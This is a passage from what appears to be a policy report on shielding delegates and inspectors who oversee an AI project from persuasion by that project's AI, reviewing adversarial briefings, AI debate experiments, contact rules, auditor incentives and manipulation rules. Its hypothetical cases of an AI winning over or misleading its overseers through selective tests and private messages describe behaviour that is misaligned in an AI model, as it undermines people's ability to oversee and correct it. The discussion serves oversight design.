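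Argument also played a part, though its influence is harder to trace. According to Beim's report, supervisors assumed that banks could manage their own risks and that markets would correct themselves, which made them reluctant to tell banks what to do. Banks promoted these ideas, but so did many economists and politicians, and the supervisors may have held them before they had any contact with bankers. The banks were therefore not solely responsible for the supervisors' beliefs.

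The New York Fed's own culture then made the problem worse. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. In such an organization, a bank only needs the senior people who approve the final wording to be inclined to trust it.

Beim relied on interviews with people looking back on a failure, who may have found it easier to blame the culture than their own judgement. He also had no comparison group of less deferential supervisors facing the same banks, so the report cannot show how much of the crisis a tougher team would have prevented.

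Still, the supervisors' position was much like that of resident inspectors at an AI project. They worked with the same institution for long periods, knew less about its products than its staff did, and needed its cooperation every day. A project's AI could make that cooperation pleasant by answering each question immediately and in full. An inspector who has received a hundred prompt and accurate answers may hesitate to formally demand the raw records, because the demand would look like an accusation.

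## Adversarial briefings: theory and tests

In an adversarial briefing, a paid critic answers the project's case before the overseers decide. The critic also takes on the awkward job of demanding the project's raw records. Courts have long relied on opposing lawyers in a similar way. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version for AI safety, in which two AI systems argue and a human judge decides which is right.

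### From safety report to vote

There is no standard procedure for briefing an assembly in this way. For the 101 delegates who have to vote on the training run, it might go like this:

1. Eight weeks before the vote, the project submits its safety report and a list of every test it has run, including tests that the report does not mention.
2. A committee of the assembly appoints the critic, a small team of engineers and lawyers with security clearance. The member states pay the team from a fixed budget that the project does not control.
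3. The critic gets the full test records, access to the project's existing models and enough computing power to run its own tests.
4. The critic writes a response as long as the summary of the safety report. It may say that it found nothing serious.
5. The project replies in writing, and both sides then take questions at the same hearing.
6. The delegates receive the report, the response and the reply as one document, which prints the relevant test record next to each disputed claim.

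Pay is probably the hardest part to get right. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes an earlier model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which a decision-maker cannot see how hard her investigators work. In that model, she does better with two advocates who want opposite decisions than with one neutral investigator, and the advocates' pay depends only on what she decides. But a critic paid a bonus for every refusal would have a reason to attack safe systems as well. A bonus for each fault that an independent panel confirms seems safer.

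### What a rival does to the evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed parties who can withhold facts but cannot fake them. In their model, the decision-maker learns the whole truth if, whatever it is, at least one party wants her to know it. The delegate who heard only about the six passes among 20 safety tests was 98.6% sure that the system was safe. A critic with the same records would show her the 14 failures, and her confidence would drop to 0.05% even if she did not suspect the project of picking its results.

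A project that can choose which tests to run has more power than one that can only hide results. In the earlier training-run example, 30 of the 100 systems were safe. The project's test passed all 30, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The overseer could then be only 50% sure that each system that passed was safe, which was just enough for her to approve all 60.

A critic who wants refusals and can run any test could then choose one that flags every unsafe system and 29 of the 30 safe ones. Of the 60 systems that passed the project's test, 59 would be flagged, and only 29 of those (49%) would be safe. The overseer would refuse all 59, leaving the project with one approval.

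The project can guarantee itself 30 approvals by running a perfect test, because nothing the critic adds can change the overseer's mind once she knows for certain that a system is safe. The critic can limit the project to those 30 by running a perfect test too. Approval therefore falls from 60% to 30%, the true share of safe systems, and the overseer is right about all 100 proposals instead of 70. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) prove in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* that opposed parties with an unlimited choice of tests reveal everything under fairly mild conditions.

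A critic without access changes much less. Suppose it can run only one test from outside, which flags one in ten unsafe systems and no safe ones. It would catch 3 of the 30 unsafe systems that passed the project's test, and the approval rate would fall from 60% to 57%.

A weak critic is more useful when it speaks second. The inspector who always ran her test and caught half of all unsafe systems made no difference, because the project could switch to a laxer test that passed 60 of the 70 unsafe systems. A critic who speaks second with the same test can decline to run it if the project switches. The overseer then knows that only 30 of the 90 systems that pass are safe, and refuses them all. The project therefore has to keep its stricter test, the critic catches 15 of the 30 unsafe systems that pass it, and approval falls to 45%.

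### When competition hides information

Competition does not always bring out more information. In an example from *Competition in Persuasion*, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Each company can reveal whether its drug works for that patient or say nothing. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work.

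| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25% each | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% each |

The percentages are shares of all patients. Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both reveal what they know. Two AI projects competing for the same licence could stay equally silent about their own systems. The outcome changes if each company can also test the other's drug, because each would then expose its rival's failures.

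Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the condition under which competition can never leave the decision-maker with less information than collusion would. Whatever the other parties reveal, each party must be able, on its own, to add exactly enough information to reach any more informative result that all of them could reach together. The condition fails if one side's tests are limited or if each side may examine only its own product. This is an argument for giving the critic in an adversarial briefing the same access and computing budget as the project's own safety team.

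Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that if two parties with directly opposed interests can repeat their tests as often as they like, the decision-maker learns the truth in most cases, even if each party has only one imperfect test. With a very limited set of tests, however, adding an opponent can reduce what the decision-maker learns.

These models leave out two problems that matter in an assembly. Tests take resources, and one party can drown out another with useless messages. A project whose AI writes thousands of accurate pages could bury a critic's three important ones, so the procedure above limits both sides to the same length.

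### Two senders in the laboratory

Wu and Ye (2021), in a different paper called *Competition in Persuasion*, tested the theory on 197 students. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls, so the chance of red was 30%, the same figure as in the training-run example. The receiver earned money for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could choose a perfect test, no test, or a noisy test that identified every red ball but misidentified blue balls as red one time in five.

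Lone senders behaved much as the theory predicts and picked the noisy test 66% of the time. Receivers guessed correctly in 86% of rounds. In other sessions, a second sender who wanted the receiver to guess blue saw the first sender's test and result before choosing his own test. Receivers then guessed correctly in 93% of rounds, so adding the opponent halved their error rate.

In theory, the threat of an opponent should have made the first sender use the perfect test every time. First senders used the noisy test less, but they still chose it most often. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the gain in information to what the second sender added and 27% to greater candour from the first. Second senders and receivers made enough mistakes that the first sender earned as much from the noisy test as from the perfect one. An AI project might likewise keep choosing flattering tests after the assembly appoints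 a critic, and the assembly would then depend on what the critic finds.

The students also knew exactly how often each test went wrong, which delegates rarely do. Wu and Ye mention another experiment in which a legislature learned no more from several committees with different interests than from a single committee, apparently because the extra information confused its members.

### Opposed lawyers and devil's advocates

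Researchers had compared opposed advocates with a single neutral source long before anyone tested AI debaters. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind had students judge an assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Some of the students first read other cases that led them to expect guilt. They then heard the facts from either two opposed lawyers or one neutral presenter. The expectation influenced their verdicts less when they heard two lawyers.

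The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška objected that the neutral version did not resemble any real alternative. In continental European courts, the judge questions witnesses and decides what to look into, whereas the students in the experiment only listened. The researchers also supplied the facts in both versions, so the experiment did not test whether opposed lawyers uncover more of them. For overseers of an AI project, finding the facts may matter more than hearing them presented in a balanced way.

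Training as a judge does not remove the biases that a second advocate is supposed to correct. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which professional magistrates gave too much weight to the first number they saw, or changed their answer when researchers framed the same question differently. An experienced inspector may therefore still need a critic.

Asking one of its own members to play devil's advocate could save an assembly money, but may be less useful than hearing from someone who sincerely disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two in 2001 in groups discussing a compensation claim for a personal injury. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups in which the researchers had openly assigned someone to disagree. Even devil's advocates who were known to believe what they argued had less effect than members who disagreed without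 being assigned to. People may treat assigned criticism as a performance and stop thinking about it.

These were small discussion groups, whereas an outside team with access to the records brings new facts as well as disagreement. Still, the assembly would probably do better to recruit critics who already have doubts about the project than to assign the role to whichever official is free.

### Two AI debaters or one AI adviser

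In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two AI debaters, who had the full text, argued for different answers and could support them with quotations that a program checked against the story. The human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people answering unaided. Those debaters were much weaker than today's AI systems, but the set-up resembles an adversarial briefing with full access because both sides can see records that the person deciding cannot.

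Much of that success seems to come from the debaters' access to a passage the judge can't read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the benefit of debate in this kind of experiment shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Debaters may help mainly by finding the right page, which is also hard for an inspector with 10,000 pages of test records.

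Two later experiments measured people's answers before and after they heard from the AI, and compared debates to advice from a single AI. The researchers assigned each adviser a side, so about half of the advisers argued for the wrong answer. Every question had two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
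| Rahman and colleagues: claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: little-known technologies | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom were sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants could question the AI in both the 448 debates and the 448 sessions with a single adviser. The debates made people more accurate, while the single adviser on average did not.

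The adviser was more persuasive than that average suggests. When the adviser argued for the right answer, 75% of the judges who had begun with the wrong one changed their minds. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the judges who had begun with the right one still held it at the end. Judges often followed the adviser whether the advice was right or wrong. A delegate who relies on the project's chatbot has the same difficulty telling a sound argument from an unsound one.

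Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the adviser and as both debaters. Their 507 participants judged statements about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Accuracy rose by 16 points after a debate, but the people in that group had started below chance, so some would have improved by guessing. They finished about 9 points above the people who heard a single adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of around 90 people.

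Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that an opponent helps ordinary people resist a wrong AI adviser. But the help is modest, since people who heard both sides still got 30% of the answers wrong in one experiment and 42% in the other.

Voting could correct some of these mistakes. When Carro and colleagues combined individual answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. If each of 101 delegates were right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But delegates who hear the same debate will tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be much lower. Discussing the question in groups after the debate did not help, as accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

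### Style, order and evidence

A debate helps only if the side with the better case tends to win. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much presentation can interfere with this. Each of 369 people read a debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a manipulative style, for example by making them longer or filling them with jargon, while keeping the facts the same.

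The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants could tell afterwards which side had used the manipulative style, and those who could were less likely than the others to have sided with it. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one AI judge, so an average attempt at manipulation might have a smaller effect. But a project with a highly persuasive AI would select its arguments in much the same way.

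Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the truth came first may have been easier. If speaking order did cause the difference, it would be a concern for a critic who always responds after the project has spoken. An assembly could avoid the problem by giving delegates both documents at once.

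People who mentioned physical evidence when they explained their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Careful readers may have been better at the task anyway. Even so, the result is a reason to print test records beside the disputed claims, so that delegates don't have to search for them.

All of these participants judged questions with known answers, unlike the question of whether a training run is worth the risk. A critic can help delegates most directly with the factual claims that question depends on, such as whether the project left out a test or whether an earlier model really passed.

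### When an AI reads the briefing

Some delegates will ask an AI assistant to read both sides and tell them who is right. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They had weaker AI models judge whether stronger ones had solved programming and logic problems correctly. Adding a critic, which was free to agree with the solution, improved the judgements in three of five pairs of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the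 judge, and the judge did much less checking when it had a critique, treating the critic's objection as one more opinion to summarise.

A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a different result for weak judges. Letting the first debater answer the critique made a deliberately weakened AI judge nearly as accurate as a normal judge that had heard only one exchange. The project's written reply is probably worth keeping for delegates who know little about AI, but a longer exchange may not be.

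### Critics who see secrets

Much of what a critic would need to see, such as model weights and security tests, is too sensitive to publish. Britain has used special advocates to deal with a similar problem since 1997. These are barristers with security clearance who represent a person in hearings that he and his own lawyers may not attend, for example when the government wants to deport him on the basis of secret intelligence. They can challenge the evidence and argue that the government should disclose more of it.

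Once a special advocate has read the secret material, she may not discuss the case with the person she represents unless the court allows it. If an intelligence report places him in a certain town on a certain day, she cannot ask him where he was. A cleared critic of an AI project could face the same restriction. She might read an odd test result and be unable to ask an outside expert who would recognise it. Clearing several experts from different fields in advance would reduce this problem.

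The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, normally hears only from the government. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 requires it to appoint an outside lawyer when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judges find this inappropriate. The outside lawyer advises the court and does not represent the target.

Routine applications can still go through without an opponent, even if the facts in them are wrong. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Some of the omitted facts weakened the case against him. The court had approved all four applications without hearing an outside lawyer argue against them. A critic of an AI project that appeared only when overseers noticed a difficult question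 would miss the cases in which the project had left such a question out.

Criminal courts show that access to an adversary process is not enough if the listeners trust the technology. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) reports interviews with American public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay a lawyer, about challenging forensic software. The defenders said that judges and jurors often trusted the software because it was a machine, or because they trusted the police and scientists who used it. One found a newer DNA analysis program harder to challenge than an older one because its greater complexity made its problems harder to explain to a judge. These accounts come only from defence lawyers, who may have lost some cases because the software was right.

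### Four ways to fail

A critic whose AI is weaker than the project's may lose the argument even when the critic is right. The style effect that Liu and colleagues measured is one sign of how much presentation can matter. But the critic does not have to be as persuasive as the project if the delegates check the records. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic had to be better than the judge, but not necessarily better than the system under examination. However, Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which every oversight method tested worked less well as the overseen system became stronger, although debate coped with a given gap in ability better than the other methods.

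Borrowing the project's own AI would close the gap, but two copies of a model are likely to overlook the same problems. Debate can still be useful with the same model on both sides, as in the studies by Carro and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. Their debaters, however, argued about a question that the researchers had already set, while a critic also has to notice problems that nobody has raised.

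Using a different model as the critic would only partly solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Suppose the project's AI misses 20% of serious flaws. A critic with the same miss rate but independent errors would leave 4% undetected by either model. If the critic instead missed 60% of the flaws that the project's AI had missed, 12% would go undetected.

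The project might also win the critic over without bribery, since the critic needs its cooperation every week and may hope to work there one day. Bank supervisors in New York became deferential under similar conditions. A captured critic can be worse than none. Suppose the project's test leaves an overseer 50% sure that a system is safe, and she believes the critic catches nine in ten unsafe systems. When the critic reports no fault, her confidence rises to 50/(50 + 5), or 91%. But if the critic never reports serious faults, the chance that the system is safe is still 50%. If she requires 90% confidence, she would have refused approval without the critic, but now she grants it.

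Capture is harder to notice when the critic still complains, but only about small things. Delegates would see a lively argument about the wording of the summary and might conclude that someone had examined the tests. The assembly could check for this by occasionally planting a known flaw in the records and seeing whether the critic reports it.

Finally, a briefing can make one-sided evidence look balanced. Suppose a system has passed six tests and failed fourteen, and each side presents its three best results. A delegate then sees three passes and three failures. In the earlier example these cancel out, so she stays at her prior of 30%, although the full record would make her almost certain that the system is unsafe. The same format can also hide evidence that a system is safe. With fourteen passes and six failures, the full record would make her 99.7% sure that the system is safe, but three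 results from each side would again leave her at 30%.

Equal space for argument must therefore come with a complete table of results that both sides have checked beforehand. The critic also needs to be free to agree. If its contract obliges it to oppose every training run, delegates will soon expect an objection whatever the evidence and be unable to tell when the critic has found something serious.

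## Other safeguards: contact, staffing, voting rules and limits on the persuader

Adversarial briefings leave the project free to talk to delegates between briefings, and they fail if the critic is weak or captured. Other rules could restrict that contact, give delegates their own staff, change how they vote or limit the AI. Most of the evidence for these rules comes from theory or from experiments on the public, but researchers have tested one set of rules for inspectors in the field.

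### Contact between the AI and the delegates

The simplest contact rule lets the project address delegates only in briefings that all of them receive, with a clerk keeping the record. This stops coordinated private messages. In theory, if 48 of the 101 delegates already favour the run and the rest need to be only 50% sure it is safe, such messages raise the approval rate from 60% to 100%. The rule also lets a critic or a journalist check what the project said to everyone. Nobody has tested it on a real assembly. Its main drawback is that delegates may not ask basic questions in front of their colleagues, though the clerk could publish questions without names. The assembly could hear secret test results in a closed session with every member present.

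The rule implies a ban on private conversations with the project's AI. Delegates would send written questions, and all 101 would receive each answer. This would remove the setting in which AI has been most persuasive, but a delegate confused by part of the annex would have to wait a day for help. A milder version would allow the conversations and publish the transcripts. Neither version would stop the AI from writing the director's speeches or preparing her staff for dinner with a delegate.

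If the assembly allows conversations, it could limit their length and pace. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and pace, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters, but it still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, roughly 70% of its effect at full speed. Those conversations were short. A delegate who talked to the slow AI for an hour might read as much as she would in a quarter of an hour with the fast one, so the assembly would also need to cap the total number of words.

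A clerk or a weaker AI could also rewrite the project's answers in plain language before delegates read them. This would remove a manipulative style like the one that swayed verdicts in the experiment with detective stories, but the project would still have chosen which facts to mention.

A delay between the last briefing and the vote would let some of the persuasion fade. In the earlier rough estimate, an open conversation with each of the 53 opponents won about 11 votes. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect survived for a month, and if the same share of these delegates stayed persuaded, the project would keep four or five votes, which is still more than the three it needs. After five to ten months, it might keep only one or two, but few projects could wait that long for every decision.

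The delay works only if the project stays silent during it. Delegates would also forget some of the critic's case, and no experiment shows that good arguments outlast bad ones. Giving staff time to check the claims is probably the more dependable benefit. Votes to stop a dangerous run should be exempt from the delay.

### Analysts and AI tools of the assembly's own

A research office that answers to the assembly, with its own budget and access to the full test records, would make delegates less dependent on the project. Zelizer's experiment and the study of ride-hailing laws both suggest that staff influence what legislators do, but neither shows that good staff protect legislators from a highly persuasive opponent.

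Trusted analysts would be the most useful people for the project to win over, so the contact rules should cover them too. Career incentives are harder to deal with, because an analyst who hopes to work for the project one day has a reason to judge it leniently. The assembly could bar its analysts from joining the project for several years after they leave, but experts with few other places to work might then decline to work for the assembly.

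Delegates also need an AI that the project does not supply. It could draft amendments, compare the project's summary with the annex and list the tests that the summary leaves out. It should work from the complete records, since an ordinary web search might return little except the project's own pages. The assembly should run it on computers that the project cannot access. From a log of 101 delegates' questions, the project could learn what each one doubts and how much reassurance each wants, and the schemes for persuading a committee require that knowledge.

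Any other supplier has interests too. A commercial rival of the project might want the training run refused. Using two suppliers would help somewhat, although different models often make the same mistakes. If the international project had absorbed most of the leading developers, the assembly might have to use an older model. An older model would still be useful for finding omissions, because a critic does not have to be as capable as the system it examines.

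### A higher burden of proof, a larger majority

Delegates could demand more certainty before they approve anything. In the earlier example, a higher threshold kept out nearly all the unsafe systems without blocking any safe ones, because the project could design any test it liked. With imperfect tests, a high threshold also blocks safe systems.

Suppose 30 of 100 proposed systems are safe, and the best available test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Then 27 safe systems and 7 unsafe ones pass, so the overseer can be 79% sure that a system that passes is safe. If she requires 50% confidence, she approves all 34, but if she requires 90%, she rejects them all, including the 27 safe ones. If she can order a second, independent test with the same error rates, about 24 safe systems and fewer than one unsafe system pass both, and she can be 97% sure that each of these is safe.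 A high burden of proof therefore means either losing safe systems or spending more time on testing.

A persuasive AI could try to lower the standard of proof a delegate privately applies, for example by dwelling on the patients who would suffer from a delay. A charter can't set that standard, but it can set the majority a vote requires. The table shows how often the project wins in the assembly where 48 delegates always vote yes and the 53 opponents start at 30%, assuming each opponent votes only on the basis of their own message.

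| Votes needed out of 101 | Opponents must be 50% sure | Opponents must be 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (simple majority), private messages | 100% | 89% |
| 68 (two thirds), private messages | 100% | 39% |
| 76 (three quarters), private messages | 87% | 36% |
| Any of these, public report | 60% | 33% |

If opponents vote yes once they are 50% sure that the system is safe, a two-thirds rule does nothing against coordinated private messages. The project now needs 20 of the 53 opponents instead of three. When the system is unsafe, it can send a false "yes" to 20 of them at random, and an opponent who receives a "yes" is still right to be 53% sure that the system is safe. If opponents need to be 90% sure, each can receive a false "yes" in at most 1 in 21 unsafe cases. The project can then send a false "yes" to 20 opponents at once in only about one in eight unsafe cases, so its approval rate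 drops to 39%. A public report does better than a larger majority in every row of the table, which is a good argument for putting the contact rule first.

Requiring a larger majority helps more against ordinary persuasion. The 11 votes from the rough estimate would bring the project's total to 59, enough for a simple majority but nine short of two thirds.

The drawback is that 34 delegates can block a decision that the other 67 want. If the same rule covered motions to restrict the project, the project would need only 34 delegates on its side to block any new restriction. The charter should therefore require a large majority to approve a run but only a simple majority, or even less, to stop one.

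### Tests fixed before the results are known

Fixing the tests and the pass mark in advance would prevent the project from picking favourable results afterwards. Suppose the assembly uses the 20 independent tests, each of which safe systems pass 70% of the time and unsafe ones 30%, and announces beforehand that it will approve only systems that pass at least 11. About 95% of safe systems and fewer than 2% of unsafe ones would qualify, so the delegates could be 96% sure that a qualifying system was safe. The project whose system passed six could no longer present those six as a favourable result.

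The overseers or their analysts have to choose the tests. A project that announced its own test in advance and reported the result honestly would be in the same position as the prosecutor, who gained by making that kind of commitment.

Fixed tests also have drawbacks. Engineers who know the tests can train a system to pass them, so the assembly might publish the subjects and the pass mark but keep the questions secret. Real safety tests overlap, which makes 20 passes less informative than in the example. A list drawn up in January may not cover a danger that researchers discover in June, so the critic should be able to add a test at any time, with the reason on record.

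### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on how to keep inspectors honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed the rules for a random half of the auditors' clients.

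Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

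The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The old rules continued to apply to 240 of them. The other 233 faced four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
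- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat checks found that 59% did. The table shows that auditors had reported readings just under the limit for a suspicious number of plants.

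| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | In auditors' reports | In repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme. Plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

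Judging by the 39% in the table, the reform did not end false reporting. It also did nothing about plants that filed no audit, about three in ten in both groups. An AI project that refused to admit inspectors would pose a similar problem.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes support one another. Repeat checks give an auditor only a weak reason to be honest if she still needs the plant to rehire her, and if nobody checks the readings, a plant can undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment.

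Rotation alone did not prevent false reports, which were common even though the old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. This may be because the plant also chose the next auditor. The studies of factories and restaurants suggest that rotation may still help inspectors notice more, but an AI inspectorate should rotate experienced people between sites rather than rely on newcomers.

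The experiment tested incentives, not persuasion. The auditors who invented readings did so knowingly, and the new rules made inventing them less profitable. If an AI has persuaded an inspector, she believes her own report, so paying her to be honest would not change it.

Repeat checks carry over best, because they catch honest mistakes as well as lies. The second team should not hear the project's explanations or read the first team's report until it has taken its own measurements. It should also choose its own route, since repeating the first team's readings would not reveal a building the first team never entered. If inspectors visited four times a year and a second team repeated a random 20% of visits, the chance of at least one repeat in any year would be 59%. Paying inspectors for accuracy would give them a reason to doubt a smooth explanation, and assigning them at random would give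 the project less time to study them.

These measures require something that two teams can measure separately. Inspectors can count chips twice, rerun a safety test or compare a list of tests with the computer logs, but they cannot use a repeat check to settle whether a training run is worth the risk. In Gujarat, the flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, not counting the cost of the repeat checks. Even a much larger increase would be small next to an AI project's budget.

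### Labels and disclosed instructions

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Labelling a chatbot as an AI seems to have almost no effect on how persuasive it is.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing drug imports. Participants saw a label saying that an expert AI had written the message, a label saying that a human policy expert had written it, or no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support rose by 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views so that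 the messages would have an effect that a label could reduce.

Earlier results had been mixed. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it.

Disclosing what the AI is trying to do works better. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, one saw a prominent AI label, and one saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

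| What participants saw | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of participants in every group realized that they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Disclosing the AI's instructions halved the effect, and the estimated effect fell for all 60 policies. By contrast, a general warning that the AI would try to persuade people made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*. The AI's instruction to hide its goal may have caused much of the reaction in the newer experiment, but that experiment did not test the parts of the disclosure separately.

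Standard advertising labels are probably too weak. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an online shopping experiment, found that only 22% of people who talked with a persuasive chatbot noticed any bias. Labels like those online shops already use did not seem to make the persuasion easier to notice.

An assembly could require the project's chatbot to display its full instructions at the start of every conversation, and have inspectors confirm that the project uses them. This would take almost no time. Delegates already know that the project wants to do its training run, so the disclosure would matter most when the AI acts as a helpful assistant and its purpose is less obvious. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices. A project could also train a preference into its AI, and the displayed instructions would then look harmless.

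### European and company rules on manipulation

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", a phrase that could easily include inspectors and parliamentarians. It mentions persuasion separately from deception. The code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, so a model could deceive people with true statements.

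The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, but it shows developers one way to comply with the AI Act. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones. Developers who sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The rules apply to models that developers place on the European market, so an international project that kept its models to itself might escape them.

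Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets it at the point where a model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Google calls the threshold exploratory. The April 2026 version of the framework was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included an assessment of the new model against the threshold, with outside testers.

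*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments measuring manipulation with 10,101 participants on public policy, finance and health. Google DeepMind (2026) says it measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. Measuring attempts would be useful to an assembly because it could reveal an AI that manipulates people without being told to.

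The framework has a large gap in its protection of overseers. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google requires safeguards on its behaviour only when it releases the model to outsiders. Internal use is subject only to ordinary controls such as background checks and access restrictions. Under these rules, a developer could use its own unreleased model to plan a campaign aimed at its regulators without those safeguards. By contrast, the framework does cover high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticises the framework's reliance on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

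OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Google's document. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The limits on customers may not restrict what the company does with its own models.

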